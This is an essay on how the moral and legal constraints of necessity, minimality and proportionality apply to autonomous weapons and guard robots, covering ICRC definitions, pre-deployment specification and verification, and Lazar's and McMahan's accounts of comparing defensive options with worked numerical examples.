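# Necessity, Minimality and Proportionality in Autonomous Systems' Use of Force: Specification and Checking Before Deployment

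## Force, autonomous systems and checking in advance

Necessity, minimality and proportionality are moral and legal constraints on the use of force. Necessity rules out force when a less harmful course of action would protect well enough. Minimality requires a defender to choose the least harmful of the courses of action that would work about equally well. Proportionality rules out harm that is excessive in relation to the harm it prevents. All three developed as rules for people, who apply them at the moment they use force or hold back. An autonomous weapon system applies force when nobody is making that judgement. If it is to respect the constraints, people must beforehand both arrange that it will and check that the arrangement will hold in circumstances nobody has yet seen.

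### What an autonomous weapon system is

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention once a person has activated it. This definition follows *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) issued in its current form in March 2026.

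The system "selects" a target only in the sense that it compares sensor readings with a target profile, which describes a type of target rather than a particular individual. The sensors measure things such as heat, shape, speed, weight or radio signals, and the weapon fires when the readings match the profile. A profile might consist of the infrared signature of a type of tank, or its shape, speed and direction of travel. The user decides where and when to switch the weapon on, and it can fire at anything that fits the profile in that place during that time.

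Under this definition, the technology can be very crude and need not include artificial intelligence. An anti-personnel landmine qualifies because it works after the person who laid it has left, with a pressure plate as its sensor and a weight as its target profile. More elaborate systems in service include close-in weapon systems, which are fast-firing guns, best known from warships, that use radar to find and shoot down missiles in the last seconds of their approach. Active protection systems on tanks and other vehicles detect an incoming rocket or shell and launch a countermeasure to destroy it before it hits. A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until a target appears. With many models a person confirms the target, but some can dive on a target, such as an enemy radar, without anyone confirming it.

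Many automated military systems fall outside the definition. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) describes an engagement as a sequence that includes acquiring, tracking and identifying possible targets, ranking them, timing the shot and guiding the munition to the target. A machine can do several of these tasks while a person still picks the target. So a missile that steers itself to a ship chosen by the crew that fired it is not an autonomous weapon in this sense, and neither is software that only recommends targets to an officer.

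Governments have taken more than ten years to come close to a common definition of lethal autonomous weapons. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on one, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Just before its adoption, the chair of the talks explained how to read it, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record. The chair said that the definition depends on what a system is capable of, whatever its designers intended. The chair also distinguished between assigning a weapon a particular group of targets that the attackers have identified themselves, such as a given formation of vehicles, and assigning it a class of targets within which it determines what to strike. In the second case, the fact that people defined the class does not by itself exclude the weapon from the definition. It is still unclear whether the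 agreed text will ever bind anyone. States meeting in November 2026 gave the expert group two more years to draft an instrument and put off deciding its legal force, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports.

The same arrangement can occur outside war, as when a robot that guards a depot or patrols with the police can stun, restrain or shoot someone without a person ordering that particular act. The ICRC sets law enforcement aside, but the UN General Assembly's December 2025 resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* affirms that human rights law, which governs policing, applies to autonomous weapons alongside the law of war. Guard robots also make the constraints easier to think about, since there may be only one intruder and one door.

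### How the constraints differ

People often confuse necessity with proportionality. The philosopher Jeff McMahan separates them with an example in *Proportionate Defense*. Someone is about to pinch another person viciously, and the only way to prevent it is to kill the pincher. The killing would meet the necessity requirement, because nothing less harmful would work, but it would still be disproportionate, so the victim has to endure the pinch.

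Conversely, force can be proportionate but unnecessary. A murderer runs towards a house. The householder could safely bolt the door and wait for the police, but instead opens it and shoots the murderer dead. The killing is proportionate because death is not too great a harm to inflict on someone to stop a murder, at least when that person is liable to it, meaning that by his own conduct he has lost the right not to suffer it for that purpose. But the killing is unnecessary, and on the usual view the householder was wrong to do it.

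Necessity and proportionality can give different results because they compare an act of defence with different alternatives. In McMahan's account, necessity compares it with other means of averting the same threat, including retreat and negotiation, while proportionality compares it with doing nothing to prevent the threat. A defender who fails only the necessity test should have used another way to stay safe, but one who fails only proportionality has no permissible course except to submit. A program that only ranks ways of stopping a threat by how much harm they do will always return one of them. It can satisfy necessity every time and still kill someone to prevent a pinch, because its list never includes letting the threat go ahead. The option set, meaning the courses of action with which a use of force is compared, therefore has to include doing nothing.

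Minimality is a special case of necessity. Suppose the householder's bolt is broken, and a stun gun and a pistol are equally likely to stop the murderer. Minimality requires using the stun gun. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Should You Stand Your Ground* gives the popular formula for necessity as "the requirement to use the least harmful means of averting a threat". This formula fits the householder's situation well, but it fits less well when the less harmful means is also a little less likely to work. A full account of necessity has to cover that trade-off too.

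McMahan divides proportionality into two kinds. Narrow proportionality limits harm to an attacker who is liable to it, and wide proportionality limits harm to people who are not liable to it, such as bystanders. Writing about self-defence tends to focus on the attacker and writing about war on bystanders, but McMahan thinks both kinds of proportionality apply in both settings.

### Specification, verification and validation

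Anyone who says that a system "complies" with these constraints is making at least three claims, which a hypothetical example helps to separate. A robot guards the door of a warehouse with a watchman inside. It can sound an alarm, bolt the door or fire a stun device. Its makers want it to use force only when necessary, so they give it the rule that it may fire the stun device only if an armed person is within three metres of the door and bolting the door would not keep that person out.

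Specification means stating exactly what a system must and must not do, which raises the question of whether the makers have stated the rule correctly. Here they have not. The rule covers only part of necessity, because it omits the alarm, so the robot may stun a burglar who would have fled at the sound of a siren. It leaves out proportionality entirely, because it has no condition about what the intruder threatens. The robot would give the same shock to an intruder with a knife whether he had come to murder the watchman or to cut copper cable.

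Verification means checking whether the system follows the rule as stated. The makers can test the robot, or they can build a mathematical model of its controller and try to prove that it never sends the command to fire while the bolt would still be enough. Attempting the proof can reveal real faults. For example, the signal from the bolt might arrive half a second late, and the controller might treat the missing signal as a broken bolt and fire. Once the makers have repaired the fault and completed the proof, they know that the controller in the model follows the rule. The proof doesn't show whether the rule is a good one, and the verified robot will still stun burglars whom a siren would have scared away.

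Validation checks whether the rule and its inputs fit the world. The robot classes a person as armed if its image-recognition software labels them that way, and at night the software may mistake a torch for a pistol. The claim that bolting the door would not keep that person out depends on a figure someone entered for how fast the bolt closes, and the bolt is slower in frost. If these inputs are wrong, the proof is still mathematically valid but starts from false premises. Rereading the code will not reveal the errors, so someone has to time the bolt on a cold night and walk up to the door in the dark carrying a torch.

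The same three questions apply to real weapons. The ICRC says an autonomous weapon's performance depends on four things: whether the target profile matches the legal definition of a military target, how accurately the sensor detects what the profile describes, how reliably the software and hardware trigger the strike, and how accurately the strike lands. The profile is largely a question of specification. Whether the software triggers a strike only on a match is a question of verification. Sensor and strike accuracy are mostly questions of validation, because a proof about the software would have to assume error rates that only measurement under realistic conditions can supply.

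The division is less clear for target profiles. The ICRC contrasts a profile based on the signature of a type of enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match, with one meant for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, which a truck full of fleeing civilians may match very well. The truck profile could be described either as a bad statement of the rule "strike only military targets" or as a passable statement of it used in the wrong place. In an empty desert where the army drives the only trucks, the same profile might never cause an unlawful strike. Whether a target profile is correct therefore depends on where and when the weapon will operate.

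### Why autonomy makes advance checking harder

The manufacturer of an ordinary rifle has to show that it shoots where the soldier points it, and the soldier judges whether to shoot while looking at a particular person in a particular street. With an autonomous weapon, people have to make part of that judgment earlier. The ICRC observes that the weapon's users do not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger a strike, exactly when and where it will happen, or who else it will affect.

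The ICRC concludes that, since no person steps in after activation, whoever activates the weapon must judge in advance every strike that might follow, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. This conclusion rests partly on the view that an attack begins at activation, though the ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about this. But whenever an attack legally begins, a person who wants to know whether the strikes will be necessary and proportionate has to check before activation, because they will have no say afterwards.

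Both constraints depend on details that emerge late. Necessity depends on which other options are open when the threat appears, and proportionality on how grave the threat is and who is nearby. Even a coarse classification with ten kinds of object, twenty locations and a hundred time periods gives 20,000 combinations, without accounting for bystanders. When the targets are people, the number of combinations has no clear limit. In an example from the ICRC, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and a soldier about to shoulder one can look much alike to a sensor, though the law protects only the one who is surrendering. An object's legal status can also change. A civilian lorry that an army borrows to carry troops to the front is a lawful target only while the army is using it that way.

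"Before deployment" also covers more than one moment. Engineers and government reviewers may examine a system years before anyone uses it, with full access to its design but only a general idea of where it will be used. A commander about to activate it knows the terrain, the weather and who was in the area that morning, but cannot examine its internal workings. Both must make their assessments without seeing the circumstances at the time of the strike. Some systems use machine learning that can change how they function after activation, so the engineers' knowledge may go out of date too. Opponents have good reason to look for inputs that the testers missed. The ICRC cites spoofing, hacking and decoys among its reasons for considering autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime.

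The ICRC acknowledges that some of these difficulties exist, to a lesser degree, with other weapons. A crew that launches a long-range missile at a bridge cannot know whether a bus will be crossing when the missile lands, and armies have always written rules of engagement for situations nobody could foresee. But the missile crew has only one bridge and one arrival time to consider, and soldiers can apply their own judgement, which a target profile lacks, to situations the rules did not foresee.

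Most autonomous weapons in use today avoid the worst of the problem because of where militaries place them and what they target. They typically fire at missiles, radars and warships, in places where civilians are generally absent or kept out by barriers. Many are fixed in place, and nearly all have an operator who watches them and can call off the strike. When a ship's gun shoots down a missile, there is little to weigh in judging necessity, minimality and proportionality. The missile has no interests, the alternative is usually to let it hit the ship, and the main danger to people comes from falling debris and stray rounds. Checking such a gun mostly means testing whether it can tell a missile from an airliner or a friendly aircraft. This is technically hard, but engineers know how to test it.

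Armies have scattered mines with far less restraint, and the ICRC calls the humanitarian consequences unacceptable. It also sees the limits on other autonomous weapons loosening, as militaries invest in swarms, in artificial intelligence for targeting, and in offensive systems such as loitering munitions that can attack a wider range of targets in more kinds of places. When a loitering munition is over a town, there may be people in its target's vehicle and in the street beside it, and there may be another way to stop the vehicle, all of which somebody would have to weigh before launch.

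## Necessity and minimality: comparing the available options

If there is another way to stop a vehicle, someone has to decide whether the munition is still necessary. The popular rule of using the least harmful means does not settle this when the gentler method might fail. Seth Lazar's *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012) is the fullest attempt at a better definition. Lazar, a philosopher, starts from the ordinary English meaning of "necessary" and revises the definition each time he finds a counterexample. His cases involve people with guns, but each revision adds something that a machine's specification would also need.

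### Whose harm counts, and on whose evidence

In ordinary English, one thing is necessary to prevent another if nothing else would prevent it. Lazar therefore starts with the idea that a defensive harm is necessary if and only if the defender could not avert the threat by doing less harm to the attacker. If the defender can save his life either by killing the attacker or by breaking her leg, he must break her leg.

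This definition counts only harm to the attacker. Suppose the defender can shoot her in the arm or the leg. Either wound would be equally bad for her and equally sure to stop her, but a shot at the leg might also hit a bystander. He should obviously aim at the arm, but the definition gives him no reason to. Lazar argues that harm to bystanders can't be left to proportionality, using a case in which the defender is also protecting the lives of nine more people. Risking harm to one bystander to save ten people may well be proportionate, but it is unnecessary when a shot at the arm would save the same ten. The definition therefore has to cover harm to everybody.

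The comparison cannot count everybody's harm equally. Wounding an attacker in the leg and injuring a bystander might together do less harm than wounding the attacker in the arm, and simple addition would then favour the shot that injures the bystander. Lazar therefore counts morally weighted harm, which counts more or less depending on who suffers it and how it comes about. McMahan reached much the same view independently in *The Limits of Self-Defense*. In one of his cases, a woman can stop a murderer either by breaking his arm or by a means that leaves him unhurt but breaks a bystander's finger. She should break his arm. But there is a limit to how much less the murderer's harm counts. If she must either kill him or give a bystander a painful bruise, McMahan thinks she should bruise the bystander. How much less an attacker's harm should count depends on how much harm he is liable to, which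 is a question about narrow proportionality.

In the next case, a defender shoots his attacker dead across a desk. He doesn't know, and couldn't be expected to know, that a hidden button beneath the desk would have raised an impenetrable barrier between them. The killing was unnecessary given all the facts, but it was the least harmful way to save his life given his evidence. An option can also turn out to be less harmful than the evidence suggested. Suppose a defender who could have shot his attacker instead throws a grenade at her while a bystander is next to her. By a fluke, her body blocks the blast and everyone survives. In hindsight the grenade was the less harmful option, but throwing it was a terrible choice given what he knew.

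Lazar judges necessity by what a reasonable agent could conclude from the evidence available to the defender. His main reason is that almost every defensive killing is unnecessary on the full facts. Wherever a defender can shoot an attacker dead, there is usually some spot and angle at which the same bullet would have disabled her without killing her. If necessity depended on such facts, lethal defence would almost never be permissible, which Lazar calls "a very short route to pacifism". He also considers a smaller change, which is to define necessity in terms of risking harm instead of inflicting it. This resolves the grenade case, since throwing grenades near bystanders is riskier than taking an aimed shot. It doesn't resolve the button case, because pressing the button would have risked less harm than shooting, so the definition needs both changes.

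Lazar leaves open what makes an agent reasonable and when evidence counts as available. This gap is tolerable when the case involves two people in a room, but it is larger for a guard robot because the evidence is spread across several places. If the engineers knew that the building had a security barrier and never connected the robot to it, shooting an intruder may be necessary on the robot's evidence but not on theirs. Since the engineers wrote the robot's list of options, it seems right to judge that list by what they could reasonably have known.

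### Why a fixed chance of success does not work

So far, the definition treats an option as either averting a threat or failing to. Lazar regards this as the important mistake in the usual accounts. Suppose the defender can disarm his attacker, breaking one of her ribs, with a 0.5 chance of saving his life, or shoot her dead, with a 0.9 chance. Both options *could* avert the threat and disarming risks less harm, so the definition requires him to disarm her. It would require this even if disarming had only a 0.1 chance of saving him, so it gives almost no weight to his survival.

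One fix is to compare only options whose chance of success exceeds some threshold, but any particular threshold looks arbitrary. Lazar next tries using proportionality to set it. The defender may seek the best chance he can get without inflicting disproportionate harm, and under the necessity condition, he may then do no more harm than that chance requires. With chances of 0.5 and 0.9, this gives a sensible answer, because killing someone for a 0.9 chance of surviving her attempt at murder is probably proportionate, and no less harmful option offers as good a chance.

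However, the rule gives the same answer if disarming has a 0.85 chance of success. The defender may kill the attacker when he could have broken her rib instead, for an extra 0.05 chance of success. Lazar finds it implausible that an attacker's life should count for so little. The rule gives a worse result when the attacker will seize a bystander as a human shield if the defender shoots. With two innocent lives to save, shooting may be proportionate despite the danger to the bystander, and the rule then counts it as necessary however small its advantage over disarming.

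One could loosen the rule to compare options with a similar chance of success. Someone would then have to define "similar", and the same problem would arise at the new threshold. If options within five percentage points count as similar, the rule forbids the killing when the gap is five points and permits it when the gap is six.

McMahan uses a larger example to argue against the same rule, which selects the least harmful option from only those most likely to succeed. Ten culpable people are about to kill a hundred innocent people. A third party can kill all ten, with a 99 percent chance of saving the hundred, or kill just one, which is certain to save the hundred but also kills two bystanders as a side effect. McMahan considers both options proportionate. The rule would require the second because it is more likely to succeed. He thinks the third party must instead kill all ten and accept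 the one percent risk of failure, and this seems right.

### The pairwise test

The earlier definitions fail because they rank the two concerns, putting either protection or restraint first. Lazar concludes that the two must be weighed directly against each other. On his final definition, a harm is necessary if and only if a reasonable agent with the defender's evidence would judge that, compared with each less harmful alternative, the extra protection gained justifies the extra weighted harm risked. In practice, this means working out how much more harm the proposed act risks than each alternative and how much more protection it gives, then deciding whether the protection is worth the harm.

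Lazar gives no scale for the disarming case, so the numbers here are invented to illustrate the test. Suppose a death counts as 100 and a broken rib as 2, and harm to the attacker is given a quarter of its full weight. Shooting then inflicts 25 units of harm and averts an expected 90. Disarming inflicts 0.5 and, if it works half the time, averts an expected 50. Shooting therefore inflicts 24.5 more units of harm than disarming but averts 40 more, so it passes. If disarming works 85 percent of the time, shooting still inflicts 24.5 more but averts only 5 more, so it fails. The result changes when disarming works about 65 percent of the time, though this threshold would move if the threat were less grave or the attacker's life counted for more.

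Thomas Hurka had already proposed a similar comparison for war in *Proportionality and Necessity* (2008). He observed that a gentler alternative can cause harm when it fails, and the comparison should include that harm. For example, failed diplomacy may give an aggressor time to arm, which makes the eventual war bloodier. Similarly, a guard robot that sounds a siren before doing anything else gives a burglar time to leave, but a determined burglar could use that time to take a hostage.

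Lazar illustrates the comparison by reducing each option to a pair of numbers, the weighted harm it risks inflicting and the harm to the victims that it can be expected to avert. Any injury to the defender is subtracted from the second number. Compared with [10, 10], an option of [11, 10] fails because it inflicts one more unit of harm and averts no more. An option of [15, 14] also fails because it inflicts five more units to avert four more, so one unit is superfluous. An option of [15, 15] would pass because the five additional units inflicted would avert five more.

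Write *h* for the harm an option inflicts and *a* for the harm it averts. An option *i* passes if, for every available option *j* that inflicts less harm,

h(i) − h(j) ≤ a(i) − a(j).

Rearranging the terms makes the test easier to compute. An option passes if none of the less harmful options scores higher on harm averted minus harm inflicted.

Minimality follows as a special case. When two options avert the same amount of harm, the right-hand side is zero, so the more harmful one cannot pass, however small the difference. When they avert nearly the same amount, the right-hand side is small and allows correspondingly little extra harm, so nobody has to define "about equally effective".

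More than one option can pass the test. In another of Lazar's cases, a defender can shoot his attacker, behead her with a samurai sword, disarm her by breaking her arm, or do nothing. Shooting is the most likely to work, while beheading and disarming are equally likely. Beheading fails the test because disarming protects him just as well and does far less harm. Disarming passes, and so does shooting if its better chance of saving his life justifies killing her. He may then shoot or, if he is reluctant to kill, disarm her. If disarming were not an option, beheading would pass too, even though shooting does no more harm and is more likely to work. This is because the test compares an option only with *less* harmful ones, so it doesn't rule out a defender, or a machine, choosing a needlessly ineffective weapon.

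McMahan also compares options in pairs, but his version keeps only the best option, or those tied for best. He raises what he calls a powerful objection to this method. Option A may be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C, because something may matter between A and C that did not matter in the other two comparisons. Eliminating options pair by pair could then remove the right one. The formula above avoids this problem because it gives each option a single score, and scores can always be ranked. But it does so by assuming that everything relevant about an option fits into two numbers that stay the same whatever the alternative, which is the assumption the objection challenges. McMahan thinks the problem may affect any method of choosing among defensive options, which is fair, but a specification still has to include one.

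### Doing nothing as an alternative

Letting the threat take its course inflicts no harm and averts none, so that option has the pair [0, 0]. Substituting those zeros for the values of *j* in the formula gives h(i) ≤ a(i), which means that the harm inflicted must be no greater than the harm averted, both suitably weighted. This is a proportionality condition, so on Lazar's account a harm that passes the necessity test is also proportionate whenever doing nothing is among the options.

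Much of the apparent disagreement between Lazar and McMahan is about how to classify objections to an act. McMahan holds that only proportionality compares an act with letting the threat go ahead, whereas Lazar's list of alternatives includes putting up with the pinch. Both forbid killing the pincher, but Lazar would call it unnecessary as well as disproportionate. McMahan decides questions of necessity by turning them into questions of proportionality. If a woman can stop a murderer without harming him but will be bruised, McMahan treats the bruise as what will happen by default and considers whether killing the man would be a proportionate way to avoid it, which it clearly would not be.

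The accounts do give different verdicts when no harmless option exists. Lazar imagines a defender whose foot is on a pressure pad while an attacker prepares to break his wrist. Keeping his foot down fires a dart that kills the attacker, while lifting it fires one that puts her in hospital for a year. Either dart saves his wrist. Lifting his foot passes the necessity test because it gives the same protection with less harm, but a year in hospital is far too much to inflict to save a wrist. Lazar concludes that the defender must lift his foot as the lesser wrong, but cannot justify doing so as self-defence. So proportionality needs its own baseline, in which the defender inflicts no harm, even when none of his options would achieve that.

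Lazar believes that passing the necessity test guarantees proportionality as long as the defender has at least one proportionate option. The formula supports this only if the proportionate option is also less harmful than the one being tested. If a defender can choose only between [5, 4] and [10, 12], the first option passes despite being disproportionate, because there is no less harmful option to compare it with. A designer can rule out such cases by checking proportionality separately.

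Another argument against merging the constraints comes from *In Defence of Necessity* (Uniacke, 2023), which uses the example of someone who finds children suffering from the heat in a locked car. The rescuer can use a screwdriver, which may not break toughened glass, or somebody's valuable antique war club, which will. Deciding whether they need the club mainly requires predicting how the tools will affect the glass, but deciding whether the children's safety is worth the club requires a value judgement. Similarly, engineers can measure how often a projectile stops a running man, but not how much his injury should count.

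The baseline for comparing options also needs care. In *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*, McMahan points out that nobody can refrain from an act without doing something else, even if only standing still, and that philosophers have found seemingly decisive objections to most proposals for which alternative should be the baseline. He now doubts that any general formula will identify the right one. A robot's designers can at least stipulate a baseline, but they have to specify what the robot does while it holds fire and what then happens to the person it is guarding.

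### A guard robot with four options

Suppose a robot guards a watchman against an armed intruder and has four options. Holding fire causes the intruder 0 units of expected harm and averts 0; closing a barrier causes 1 and averts 6; firing a disabling projectile causes 3 and averts 9; and firing lethally causes 20 and averts 10. Lethal fire protects the watchman best, but only slightly better than the projectile. Assume that harm to the intruder counts at one quarter of its full weight because he is attacking.

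| Option | Harm to intruder | Counted at one quarter | Harm averted | Averted minus weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Close barrier | 1 | 0.25 | 6 | 5.75 |
| Disabling projectile | 3 | 0.75 | 9 | 8.25 |
| Lethal fire | 20 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

Compared with the barrier, lethal fire inflicts 4.75 more units of weighted harm and averts only 4 more, so it fails. It fails by much more against the projectile, inflicting 4.25 more units and averting only 1 more. But if the building has no barrier and the robot carries no projectiles, the only alternative is to hold fire. Lethal fire then inflicts 5 units and averts 10, so it passes. Whether the shot is necessary therefore depends on what else the robot can do, and a proof that it is necessary can be wrong if the list of options is incomplete.

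If harm to the intruder counts at full weight, lethal fire inflicts a harm of 20 to avert a harm of 10. This makes it worse even than holding fire, and the robot has to let the attack go ahead.

Parts of this result are sensitive to small changes in the inputs. Compared with the barrier alone, lethal fire would pass if the intruder's harm counted at one fifth, because the extra harm would come to 3.8. It would also pass at one quarter if the designers had rated the barrier's protection at 5 instead of 6. Compared with the projectile, lethal fire would pass only if the weight fell below about 0.06. Giving the robot a good non-lethal weapon therefore makes the verdict on lethal fire much less dependent on numbers that nobody knows precisely.

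Lazar argues that necessity is harder to satisfy when a defender is less sure that the threat is real and unjustified, because he may harm someone whose interests should not be discounted. In the example, suppose the intruder might be a harmless visitor, who threatens nobody and whose injuries would count in full. If the chance of that exceeds one in five, lethal fire fails the necessity test even when the only alternative is to hold fire. Lazar thinks soldiers are usually in more doubt than private defenders, because they seldom know how much a particular enemy contributes to the threat or whether killing him will do much to end it.

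The barrier and the projectile both pass, at either weight. A human victim could choose between them, and might accept more risk to spare an attacker. A protector's right to make that choice for someone else is less clear. McMahan considers a victim who can either kill a murderer or disable him in a way that still lets him break both her legs. He thinks she may accept the broken legs, but suspects that a third party with a duty to defend her may not accept them for her. If he is right, the robot should fire the projectile, unless the watchman has agreed in advance to accept the extra risk of the barrier.

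### Whether unnecessary harm wrongs the attacker

Nearly everyone agrees that it is wrong to shoot the intruder when the barrier would stop him, but philosophers disagree about whether doing so wrongs the intruder himself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), an attacker who is liable to a harm has no standing to complain of it, no claim to compensation and no permission to fight back. If he is not liable to unnecessary harm, he may be entitled to complain of it, to be compensated and to fight back.

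McMahan holds that necessity is internal to liability, meaning that nobody can be liable to unnecessary harm. On his view, liability settles who should bear a harm when somebody must. If the victim can walk away safely and call the police, who will restrain the attacker without hurting him, nobody has to be harmed, and killing the attacker is gratuitous. McMahan supports this with a case in which a man with a meat cleaver rushes at a skilled markswoman. One shot in one leg would stop him, but she waits until his legs line up and shoots through both with a single bullet. If she had stopped him with one bullet and then shot his other leg with a second, the second shot would plainly have wronged him. It is hard to see why using only one bullet should make the extra injury less of a wrong.

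The main statement of the opposing view is Firth and Quong (2012), *Necessity, Moral Liability, and Defensive Harm*. Helen Frowe defends a version of it in The Philosophers' Magazine. In her example, a murderer chases his victim to a cliff edge, unaware that the victim has both a gun and a parachute. Frowe thinks the murderer is liable to any proportionate means of stopping him. Shooting him when the victim could jump would breach a general duty not to cause needless harm, but it would not violate the murderer's rights. She accepts, however, that liability depends on what the harm can achieve. If the victim has already swallowed a lethal dose of poison with no antidote, harming the poisoner cannot be defensive, so there is no defensive harm for him to be liable to.

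The best argument that the shot would not violate the attacker's rights concerns self-defence. If it did violate them, he would seem entitled to defend himself against it, and a man in the middle of a murder would acquire a right to kill his victim because she neglected to use a parachute. McMahan replies that liability can hold towards one person and not towards another. The victim can avoid all harm, so the attacker is not liable to be killed by her. A third party who could stop her only by killing her has no harmless option, and must let the attacker die because the attacker is more to blame for the situation than she is. For the same reason, the attacker may not kill her in self-defence. The third party may, however, knock the gun from her hand, even if that injures the hand. McMahan thinks this is hard to explain if the attacker has no right against being killed.

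The reply makes liability more complicated, but it answers the objection. It also leaves the two sides with similar practical conclusions, since Frowe would let a bystander break the victim's legs, but not kill the victim, to prevent the needless killing.

McMahan is less certain about harm that brings a small benefit. Suppose someone who is barely negligent will paralyse a victim unless she defends herself. Killing him makes her certain to escape, while a harmless measure gives her a 99.9 percent chance. The killing is unnecessary but not quite gratuitous, since it removes a 0.1 percent risk. McMahan concedes that the negligent person might be liable to be killed, though he doubts it. The argument from gratuitous harm therefore covers the pair [11, 10] above but leaves [15, 14] open.

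If the attacker has given up his right against the harm, something else has to explain why inflicting it is wrong. Jonathan Quong later proposed that an attacker keeps his right to be rescued. Someone who could stop an attack with a small grenade that takes off one of the attacker's arms, but uses a large one that takes off both arms and both legs, has failed to rescue three limbs when saving them required no sacrifice. In *Rescue and Necessity*, Joseph and Pummer (2023) object with a case involving two buttons. Albert is trying to kill you, and a runaway trolley is about to sever three of Betty's limbs. One button stops Albert by severing his left arm and leaves Betty to the trolley. The other stops him by severing all four of his limbs and, by a separate mechanism, moves Betty to safety. If Albert and Betty have equal rights to be rescued, you may press either button, or should perhaps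 toss a coin. Yet pressing the second seems clearly wrong, so Joseph and Pummer conclude that Albert keeps a stronger right than a right to be rescued.

Their case also shows one way to misuse the formula. A program that counted Albert's limbs at one quarter and entered Betty's rescue as harm averted would weigh 0.75 units of extra harm against 3 units of extra protection and press the second button. Lazar's definition avoids this because it counts only protection for the victims of the threat being considered, and Albert has nothing to do with the trolley. The discount on harm to an attacker applies only to stopping his own attack, so the system has to record which threat each benefit relates to.

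In *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*, Steinhoff (2015) argues that culpable attackers forfeit certain rights even against unnecessary force, while innocent ones forfeit only their right against necessary force. He thinks unnecessary force is still unjustified against culpable attackers, because the necessity condition exists to protect innocent people from defenders who might be mistaken. For that purpose, he argues, defenders need not use literally the least harmful means, and the standard for what they must believe about their means is much less demanding. His rationale suits a machine that may mistake a torch for a pistol, but the looser standard does not obviously follow in that case, because the machine's designers have months to choose, while a frightened person has a second or two.

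All these writers forbid unnecessary harm, so a robot's rule for when to shoot can be the same whoever is right. The dispute does affect where the weights come from. On McMahan's view, the intruder's liability to being shot depends partly on whether shooting him is necessary, so it would be circular for designers to use that liability to set the discount in the necessity test. They have to base the discount on something they can establish beforehand, such as his responsibility for the threat.

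### Whose options, and for what purpose

The test compares the options available to "the defender", a phrase that recent work has questioned. *Necessity and Other-Defence* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2024) describes an attack that one person could stop by inflicting either ten or five units of harm and another could stop by inflicting three. The first person may inflict five if necessity applies to each agent separately, but if its purpose is to spare the target, only the three units are permissible, whoever inflicts them. The paper favours the second reading, arguing that defensive harm serves only to avert a threat. On this reading, a pedestrian who could destroy an out-of-control car with a grenade, killing the driver, must not do so if a rescuer is able and willing to stop the car with spike strips that would only injure the driver. But a pedestrian who cannot know that the rescuer will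 act may still throw the grenade, because his evidence does not include the better option.

Lazar describes a related case in which three people face three attackers. Each can survive alone only by killing, but together they could subdue all three attackers without killing anyone. Whether each may kill depends on what each has reason to believe the others will do. People under attack often have the excuse of not knowing this. The excuse is weaker for machines on a shared network, because one robot can receive data within a fraction of a second showing that another has a clear path to the barrier controls. Connecting the machines therefore adds to the options that must be compared with each one's use of force to judge whether that force is necessary.

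Oberman (2020), in *Killing and rescuing*, would compare a much wider set of options. In his example, you can either kill an attacker, which is the only way to save the victim, or drive a hiker with a snakebite to hospital, but not both. On the standard view the killing is necessary, because nothing else would save *that* victim from *that* threat. According to a University of Edinburgh summary, Oberman thinks the aim important enough to justify killing is saving a life, and since driving the hiker to hospital achieves it, the killing is unnecessary. He applies this to military intervention, noting that the most cost-effective anti-poverty programmes can save a life for as little as $3,000 to $4,000.

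McMahan resists this kind of extension because he thinks necessity concerns alternative means to a single end, so a better use of the same resources is a separate objection to an act. Oberman himself allows that police officers and soldiers may have duties that rule out the alternatives, and that a rescuer may favour someone close to her. A guard robot with one watchman to protect would probably fall under the exception for duties. That exception applies less easily to the people deciding whether to buy the robot, because they have not yet taken on the duty and could still spend the money elsewhere.

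## Narrow proportionality: how much harm a person can be liable to

In the guard-robot example, harm to the intruder counted, for illustration, at one quarter of its full weight. At that weight, a defender may use force rather than hold fire even if she inflicts up to four times as much harm on the attacker as she prevents. The right multiple presumably differs between a murderer, a careless driver and someone whom a gang has forced to attack. To choose one, designers need an account of how much harm a person can be liable to, which is the subject of narrow proportionality.

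### Forfeited rights and overridden rights

Narrow proportionality limits the harm that a person's liability can justify, and wide proportionality limits the harm that can be justified as the lesser evil. *Justifying Harm* (Rodin 2011) illustrates the two justifications with a pair of cases. In the first, the only way to save a victim from a villain is to kill the villain. The villain has forfeited his right against this harm, so killing him has a liability justification, and nobody owes his estate an apology or compensation. In the second, a man rushing to save an infant at the edge of a precipice knocks over a bystander and bruises his ribs. The bystander keeps his right, but the need to save the infant overrides it, so the rescuer has a lesser-evil justification and still owes the bystander something afterwards.

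Wide proportionality is much stricter than narrow proportionality, as McMahan explains in *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello* (2016). Harm justified by a person's liability can exceed the harm it prevents, whereas harm justified as a lesser evil must be significantly less than the harm it prevents. If nothing else will stop a man from culpably torturing someone, killing him may be proportionate even though death is worse than the torture, but no one may kill a bystander to prevent the same torture. Liability also has limits. McMahan observes that many people have been liable to death, but that nobody has ever been liable to years of continuous torture.

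A single act can breach both limits. In 1984 Bernard Goetz shot four panhandlers in a New York subway car. McMahan thinks the shooting was disproportionate in the narrow sense because of the harm it did to the four men, and in the wide sense because it endangered other passengers trapped in the car.

Harm that exceeds the narrow limit can still be permissible. Suppose someone bears only part of the responsibility for a threat and is liable to harm of at most *x*, but stopping the threat requires harm of at least *x* + *n*. The extra harm *n* is disproportionate in the narrow sense. McMahan points out that inflicting it may still be permissible if it is a lesser evil than the harm it prevents, just as a small harm to a bystander may be. He calls this a combined justification, because liability justifies *x* and the lesser evil justifies *n*. An act that breaches wide proportionality has neither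 justification, because the victim has neither forfeited nor waived her right and the harm is too great to be the lesser evil.

A specification with a fixed cap on harm to attackers would therefore forbid some permissible acts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a coerced gunman is liable to 60 units of harm and it takes 65 to stop him from killing three people. The cap would forbid stopping him, and three people would die, because the harm exceeds his liability by 5 units. To avoid this, the system has to run a second test on those 5 units, treating them much as it would treat harm to a bystander.

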